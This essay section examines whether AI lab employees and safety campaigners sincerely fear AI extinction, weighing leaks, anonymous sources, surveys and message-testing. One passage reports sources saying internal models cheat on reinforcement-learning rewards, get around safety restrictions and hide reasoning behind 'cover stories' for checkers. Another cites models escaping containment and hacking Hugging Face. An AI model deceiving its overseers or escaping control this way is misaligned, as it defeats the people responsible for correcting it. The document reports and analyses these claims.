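Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their shares vest, and that Coxon left two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing it of "gambling with our lives" is unlikely to make them more valuable.

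Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon's own fear is real, because someone faking it for money could have waited two months. It is weaker evidence that he described other people's fear correctly, because a frightened person may mistake a colleague's dark joke for a confession. His post also drew more than 115 million views and made him famous, but he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned.

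Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. This is an insider's report of people exaggerating a threat in private, and the threat is from competitors, as in Musk's advice to "always overestimate" them. A campaigner might have left out both statements, so they make the rest of Coxon's account more credible.

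The heads of the companies have little room to publicly understate the risk of extinction. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" about the potential for human extinction. Leaders who have said this publicly could be hiding only a higher probability or an earlier date. Coxon's claim is more plausible for executives and senior researchers who seldom talk to the press, or as a claim about tone. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, is more guarded than its chief executive's public statements.

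### Agreement from two colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), answered the same day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

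Hubinger still worked for a company that was preparing to sell shares, and he told the public that it didn't know how to solve its most important problem. A marketing department probably wouldn't have chosen that message. But he leads a safety team, and the danger makes his work more important. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the AI lab most concerned with safety. His statement might well have earned him his colleagues' respect there.

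Hubinger's figure was for a ten-year period, whereas Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, which was about four years away. If Hubinger expected most of the danger to come late in that period, he might put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only a few percent. This is compatible with Coxon's claim, which was only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, but combining the two into a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030 would attribute to Hubinger something he didn't write.

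Hubinger's reply also didn't mention executives toning down their language. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, came closer to suggesting this. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, junior staff and the public may both underestimate how worried the leaders are. But some senior people, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed the July petition for a mechanism to slow development (Fortune, 2026).

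### The messages that followed

Coxon's post set off a burst of messages inside Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called that a good thing. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says the Times saw the first employee's comment in a company chat, so the quote doesn't depend on a source's memory.

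These are the most private statements in the episode, because the employees were writing to colleagues and apparently did not have an outside reader in mind. The messages support Coxon's claim that staff had said alarming things to one another before he said them publicly. It is less clear what those things were. Coxon's post claimed both that AI could kill everyone within a few years and that neither company was acting responsibly, and an employee who agreed only with the second claim could have written the same message.

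The word "all" probably refers to the people in that chat, or to the writer's friends. Somebody also chose to show the conversation to a reporter, and outsiders don't know whether another colleague replied that Coxon was being ridiculous. The message is good evidence of what its writer thought but poor evidence about Anthropic as a whole, because in a company of more than 2,000 people somebody would probably have written it even if most disagreed.

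The Times also spoke to a dozen employees across several AI companies. According to the version in The Irish Times, they described encrypted chats and private dinners where workers discussed how to raise awareness of the risks. Nine of them said employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face hack in July to discuss what to do, and six said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

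People organizing a campaign have some reason to sound alarmed to one another, as the nonprofit director did when she wrote to her donor. Employees' requests that their company pause are stronger evidence of sincere concern. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and a pause could have made the employees' own shares less valuable. An employee who thought the talk of catastrophe was just good advertising would have had little reason to ask the company to act on it.

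In a BBC interview, Coxon called AI staff "genuinely frightened" and described his colleagues planning their futures around what they were building, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Dnes.bg's *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството* reports that some were considering buying land. If they actually bought it, that would be better evidence of their fear than anything they said, since few people would buy land to keep up a pretense. But it wouldn't show that they expected human extinction, because land wouldn't protect them from that. Coxon said they were worried about instability caused by rapid progress in AI, and someone could be very worried about that without expecting everyone to die.

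Anthropic told the BBC that it had always been open about AI bringing both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and didn't dispute that its staff were afraid.

### Staff who found the warnings funny

The BBC also spoke to people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale*, an Albanian account of the BBC's coverage, reports that some of them responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa".

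It doesn't make clear whether they wrote this to colleagues or to the BBC's reporter. If they wrote it to colleagues, it is private ridicule of the kind a critic of the companies would hope to find. But if the reporter was the recipient, it is an anonymous public comment, and they may have wanted to make the warnings look silly.

A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there told the BBC that the new fear of existential risk seemed exaggerated because it came with few details and little evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

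Others with inside experience have made similar objections under their own names. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid "the nature of religious arguments". Coxon has partly conceded the point about details. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

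These are serious objections to the truth of the warnings. The laughter would be evidence of pretense if it came from someone who had issued a warning, but Mesazhi doesn't report that any of these people had. The former OpenAI employee who called the fear exaggerated was accusing Coxon and others of being mistaken, not of lying.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, came closer to questioning the companies' motives. He told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi", and that AI labs find them tempting because they help to recruit certain kinds of people. He may well be right. If so, the labs will fill up with employees who believe the arguments and are frightened by them, whether or not the recruiters believe them too.

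### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

Two months later the anonymous accounts became more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

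The sources gave technical reasons. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch some of this by having the models write out their reasoning. The sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is checking. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

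Anonymous sources know that a reporter will publish what they say, so their statements aren't private in the relevant sense. Anonymity lets honest employees say things that could otherwise get them fired, but it also protects people who exaggerate, since nobody can later hold them to what they said. Employees who are losing an internal argument about whether to release a model also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who think the model is fine.

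Some of the sources may not be employees, since Mills also describes talking to people outside the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out that her report names none of the employees. Having two dozen sources makes it unlikely that one or two people with a grudge misled her, but people who work together and read the same test results are not fully independent witnesses.

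In their replies, neither company denied that employees were afraid. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Like OpenAI's pause in training, the delay is better evidence of concern than the companies' statements, though its only purpose may have been to prevent theft.

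Some of the people who call a model "too powerful to release" want the company to stop training models, and others complain that executives will put profits ahead of safety. That makes it less convincing to call the claim advertising, which was Altman's complaint about Claude Mythos. Investors did not obviously take the claim as good news either. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in premarket trading that day, though share prices fall for many reasons.

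Several of the employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. That seems to contradict Marks, who had written that the most senior people were the most concerned. The employees may have had different executives in mind, or Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers. Both may also be describing the same people. If executives do moderate their language, as Coxon claimed, an employee who hears only the moderate version would conclude that they don't understand the danger. A recording of an executive speaking privately to a friend would be more useful evidence than more employees' impressions.

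The anonymous statements in Mills's report are close to what people at the companies were saying openly. She quotes Hubinger's September post saying that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman's public praise for his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry. So her reporting gives no sign that people at the companies describe the threat as worse in public than they do anonymously, though it doesn't compare any one person's anonymous and public remarks.

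### Filmed interviews and a survey

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, has published filmed interviews with 12 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said it was at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. He also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

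These interviews are public statements by named speakers on camera, so they cannot show what anyone says in private. A researcher could compare them with private messages if any came out later. One speaker, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

Palisade admits the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. It has so far released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed, so viewers don't yet know whether the other ten people are equally worried.

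AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, tried to reach a wider group in its latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent.

Half of the answers were 10 percent or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 26 percent for the mean to reach 18. If the lower half averaged 3 percent, the upper half averaged 33. The respondents were therefore far from agreement, though headlines tend to report a single number.

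The survey has an advantage over interviews and anonymous quotations because its results are medians and means. Respondents don't have to defend a number in front of colleagues, and nobody becomes famous or loses a job over an answer. A researcher who says 10 percent in public to please an employer or attract donors could answer 1 percent here without consequences. Respondents might still pick a high or low number to influence the headline figure, but one answer among 1,489 barely moves a median. They also answered long before Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hack, when there was less pressure to join in.

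Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, however, and the survey can't show what the rest believe. If exactly half of the respondents gave 10 percent or more, they would make up about 5 percent of everyone contacted. The true share of everyone contacted who would give so high a figure could then be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent, depending on how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

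Neither extreme is likely, but even a modest difference in willingness to answer would matter a good deal. If people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be a third of those contacted rather than half. If they were half as likely to respond, perhaps because they were tired of the subject, they would be two-thirds. The survey's readers know that nine in ten people didn't respond, but nobody knows how many employees declined to talk to Mills or the BBC, or weren't asked.

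The question was also broader than Hubinger's claim. A respondent could answer 10 percent because they think AI might permanently take power from humanity without wiping it out. And the survey covers researchers in general, so it is not direct evidence of what Altman or Amodei privately believe. It does make their public warnings less surprising. If many researchers give figures like these when they have nothing to gain, an executive's similar figure needs no special explanation.

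### How both reports can be accurate

The accounts of frightened staff and amused staff could all be true if they describe different people. If the leading AI companies employed 10,000 people, of whom 1,500 were frightened and 1,500 found the idea of extinction laughable, a reporter could fill an article with two dozen people from either group and reach fewer than 2 percent of its members. The articles would read much the same if one group were ten times the size of the other, so readers can't tell from either what a typical employee thinks.

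Social pressure probably distorts what each group says. In a podcast summary, Qureshi cites a guest's view that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. An employee who is somewhat worried may therefore laugh along with colleagues who aren't. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist. He has a cause to promote, but his account fits Coxon's. In a group chat whose members had been worrying together for months, the pressure would favor expressing worry, and a skeptic might say nothing.

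People can also joke about something that frightens them. Two of the employees who spoke to the Times said that colleagues were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private AI safety chats they belonged to. Those jokes don't suggest that the signers had been pretending to be worried.

Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026, told the BBC that people in the industry laughed partly because the warnings were old and employees had not just started to think that AI would kill everyone. The Anthropic employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" made nearly the same point, so some of the "Lol" may have been aimed at the public's surprise. Jain also thought experts' views were more nuanced than the public argument suggested, and he listed concrete problems to prevent, such as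 hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions. A person who takes those problems seriously can still find it funny when a former colleague announces that everyone may be dead by 2030.

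## The private and public statements of AI safety organizations

Critics suspect that the AI safety movement's nonprofits, campaign groups and donors exaggerate the threat from AI to raise money or stay relevant. Most of the evidence about what people in the movement say among themselves is material they chose to publish, such as forum posts, surveys and reports on which messages work. This material is weaker evidence than the emails of OpenAI's founders, because its writers knew that strangers would read it.

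In 2025 OpenAI demanded more private material. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought legal documents to Tyler Johnston's door on August 19. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas for information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Encode, which had supported the California AI bill SB 53, also received a subpoena. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, recipients said OpenAI also wanted their private communications about that bill.

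OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its litigation with Musk, and that it was examining whether newly active critics had coordinated with him. The nonprofits called this intimidation. Johnston replied that The Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and complained that insurers had since refused to cover the group (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

Documents that a nonprofit hands over under subpoena go to the other side's lawyers, and outsiders see them only if someone files them in court or leaks them. OpenAI's lawyers were also looking for information about funding and contacts, so they could have read every message without checking for doubts about AI risk.

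The lack of a damaging email from a safety nonprofit is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than the lack of one from OpenAI's founders, whose messages two hostile legal teams had read. A nonprofit whose email nobody had searched would look equally honest whether its staff believed their warnings or were lying. Some of these groups are also so small that they have few internal messages to search. Johnston, for example, has no colleagues.

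### Accusations of hiding the danger

Some people inside the movement accuse their colleagues of dishonestly understating their views, whereas critics accuse them of exaggerating the threat. In a post called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy of ControlAI and Gabriel Alfour wrote that too many people they had talked to privately wanted progress toward AGI to stop but thought this was politically impossible. They said these people therefore advocated something milder and kept quiet about the rest, so that politicians would take them seriously. They wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

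Their newest example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said many safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that all AGI progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. They singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". Christiano has since warned publicly of a possible catastrophe within six months, but we can't tell from that what he was holding back then.

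The post quotes no private messages and doesn't name the people who confided in Leahy and Alfour. The two also had a reason to overestimate how many people secretly agreed with them, because others kept telling them they were a minority. They challenged anyone who shared their view to say so publicly. But people who disagreed would also have stayed silent, so silence couldn't show that someone was hiding a belief.

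One reader replied that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misstate her preference elsewhere. The reader also objected to calling silence a lie. A follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, complains that several people made this objection. In Mearsheimer's terms, the behavior would be concealment, which can still be deceptive. However, much of what Leahy and Alfour say people concealed is a policy preference. A person could put the risk above 10 percent, say so openly, and still think a scaling policy was the best available response.

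Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, made a similar complaint in 2025. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

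Soares thinks this caution makes sincere people look insincere. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, to be explicit about extinction. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a benefit to its biggest companies. Soares found their view understandable, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

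If Soares is right, people suspect regulatory capture partly because advocates play down their fears. But Cruz and Vance might have said the same about any AI regulation, however frightening its preamble. One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, thought that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode didn't favor either his view or the drafter's.

His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements and received strong praise from five. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. This looks like an understatement gap among politicians, though people often flatter an author to his face, and Soares reported the praise while asking readers to order the book.

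In the forum discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter named Buck argued that a tougher SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He thought the existing bill would still have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. He also doubted that its supporters were hiding much, because the ones he knew would happily call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no such constraints. He recommended stating concerns plainly without pretending that they were obvious to the listener.

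Another commenter argued that for some people the milder statement is the honest one. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent but believes that a badly handled halt would make things much worse can't sincerely say that AI development should just stop. The commenter compared such a statement to Iranian leftists' confident claim that the Shah's regime had to end, when much depended on how it ended.

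A third participant described people who privately wish AI development would stop but give outsiders the impression that they think stopping would be naive. The commenter who had brought up Iran agreed that this was an easy mistake and admitted to having "sometimes done so". This admission is better evidence than Leahy and Alfour's report or Soares's anecdote, because the commenter is describing their own conduct. However, it was made publicly on a forum where many readers would admire it, and it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

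### What safety researchers said anonymously in 2021

*Existential risk from AI survey results*, published in 2021 by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, provides a rough check on what the movement believed before ChatGPT existed, when fewer people were listening. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research groups and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38 percent.

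The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been as a result of humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety. The second was how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

| Cause of the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
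| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent. They included pleasant futures that still fell far short of what was possible, so they were not estimates of extinction. One respondent pointed this out and would have given a lower number if the question had been only about destroying the world.

Bensinger published the answers without names, so nobody can compare a respondent's answer with their public statements. He also stressed that respondents spoke for themselves, not for their organizations. The closest comparison comes from a reader who set the results beside about 15 earlier estimates, many of them from named researchers. The survey's figures ranked roughly fourth highest, which surprised the reader. If researchers had been inflating the danger under their own names, their anonymous answers should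 have been lower than the named estimates.

This is mild evidence against deliberate exaggeration. The earlier estimates came from different people and often answered narrower questions. The most worried recipients may also have been the most likely to reply, and Bensinger warned that knowing he thought the risk was high may have influenced some respondents.

OpenAI's draft announcement of March 2019 was much milder than an individual's estimate of a one-in-five chance of losing most of the future's value. But a company announcement and a personal probability estimate are very different kinds of statement, and these were two years apart.

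The survey also shows that an insider can misjudge his colleagues. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign more than a 10 percent chance to a loss like the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from roughly that group (58 percent) did so. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also doubted his original claim. Leahy and Alfour's statement that "many" colleagues privately feared the worst fits the survey, but 11 of 19 is far from the unanimity that insiders sometimes describe.

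Some researchers also tried to prevent exaggeration. In a public comment on the survey results, one told colleagues not to cite the survey as showing that "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in August 2020 which routes to an AI catastrophe were most likely, partly to help decide what to work on. Of these, 75 replied. People who thought the danger was imaginary would have little use for such a ranking, though an employee might answer just to fit in.

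### Testing which warnings work

In two posts titled "The AI Panic Campaign", Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, collected cases of campaign groups testing alarming messages on the public. Ben's Bites, a newsletter that summarized her argument and warned that it was relying on her point of view, names the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory among the groups. They used surveys to find which narratives best convinced people that AI would cause extinction. In one result, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

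In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with familiar problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for regulation. The plan was to gain credibility by discussing the familiar problems first, so that the catastrophe would be more believable.

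The first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the OpenAI models that escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

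The firm's summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. The improvement may not have been entirely due to Hugging Face, since the second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it made people dumber, because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber.

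The summary describes technique fairly openly, including that the full story of the hack came out "serendipitously" between the two rounds. Even a campaigner who was truly afraid would be glad to have a vivid, real example, though a critic could quote that word to make the firm sound pleased about a disaster. The firm changed the wording because of how audiences responded, and the summary doesn't discuss whether anyone believed it.

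Sincere and insincere campaigners both have reason to test their messages. A health department that is convinced a vaccine works may still test its posters. Suppose that 60 percent of sincere campaign groups test their messages and 70 percent of insincere ones do (these figures are also invented). A reader who was 80 percent confident that a group was sincere would still be 77 percent confident after learning that it had tested its messages.

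One of Engagious's findings may count slightly in favor of its unnamed client. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A client that cared only about passing the rules could have dropped the part of the script about catastrophe, which was the least convincing. Engagious instead rewrote it to make it more believable. This weakly suggests that the client wanted people to worry about catastrophe, not just to support the regulations.

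Other researchers have also found that extinction is a poor recruiting message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about it have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, citing a message test with 1,063 respondents. If they are right, a group that wanted only public attention would do better to talk about something else. Donors may respond differently, however, so warnings about extinction could still be good for fundraising.

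### When the tested message is about another danger

The suspicion grows when campaigners respond to such results by switching to a different harm. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, sought $52,750 in its Manifund proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to measure which AI harms would move people to act. The harms included job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and one measure was whether people would sign a petition. The project was meant to give campaigners results they could use immediately, but the harm that most motivates people isn't necessarily the most serious one.

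In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng objects to organizations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by a British group in which warnings about extinction largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment resonated better, and he expects many more messages on those themes. He thinks the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage data centers do.

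Soares and Ng worry about much the same behavior. Soares's complaint is that a campaigner who fears extinction but talks about data centers is understating the danger of extinction. If she privately thinks the environmental damage from data centers is trivial, she is also exaggerating that damage, as Ng complains. Comparing only her public and private statements about extinction would miss this second deception.

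A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, described a strategy of this kind in the discussion of Soares's post. The campaigner used to think people who joined for any reason would eventually come to fear extinction too. PauseAI ran media campaigns about copyright and got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art, but nobody in the group responded. The campaigner now thinks extinction should be at the center of everything PauseAI does.

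This account shows that copyright was a way to recruit people for another cause, but not that PauseAI said anything false about copyright or that its members didn't care about artists. PauseAI's published *Communication strategy* tells volunteers to show their emotions, but also to emphasize uncertainty. A group trying to frighten people as much as possible would have little reason to emphasize uncertainty, though it might do so to seem credible.

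To prove deliberate exaggeration, a critic would need a document that connects a tested message to what its writers believed. One example would be an email saying "the water figures are nonsense, but parents love them." Another would be a series of drafts in which a researcher corrects a claim and the director, without disputing the correction, restores the original because it scored better. A table of scores can't prove deliberate exaggeration by itself, because true claims in a test also receive scores.
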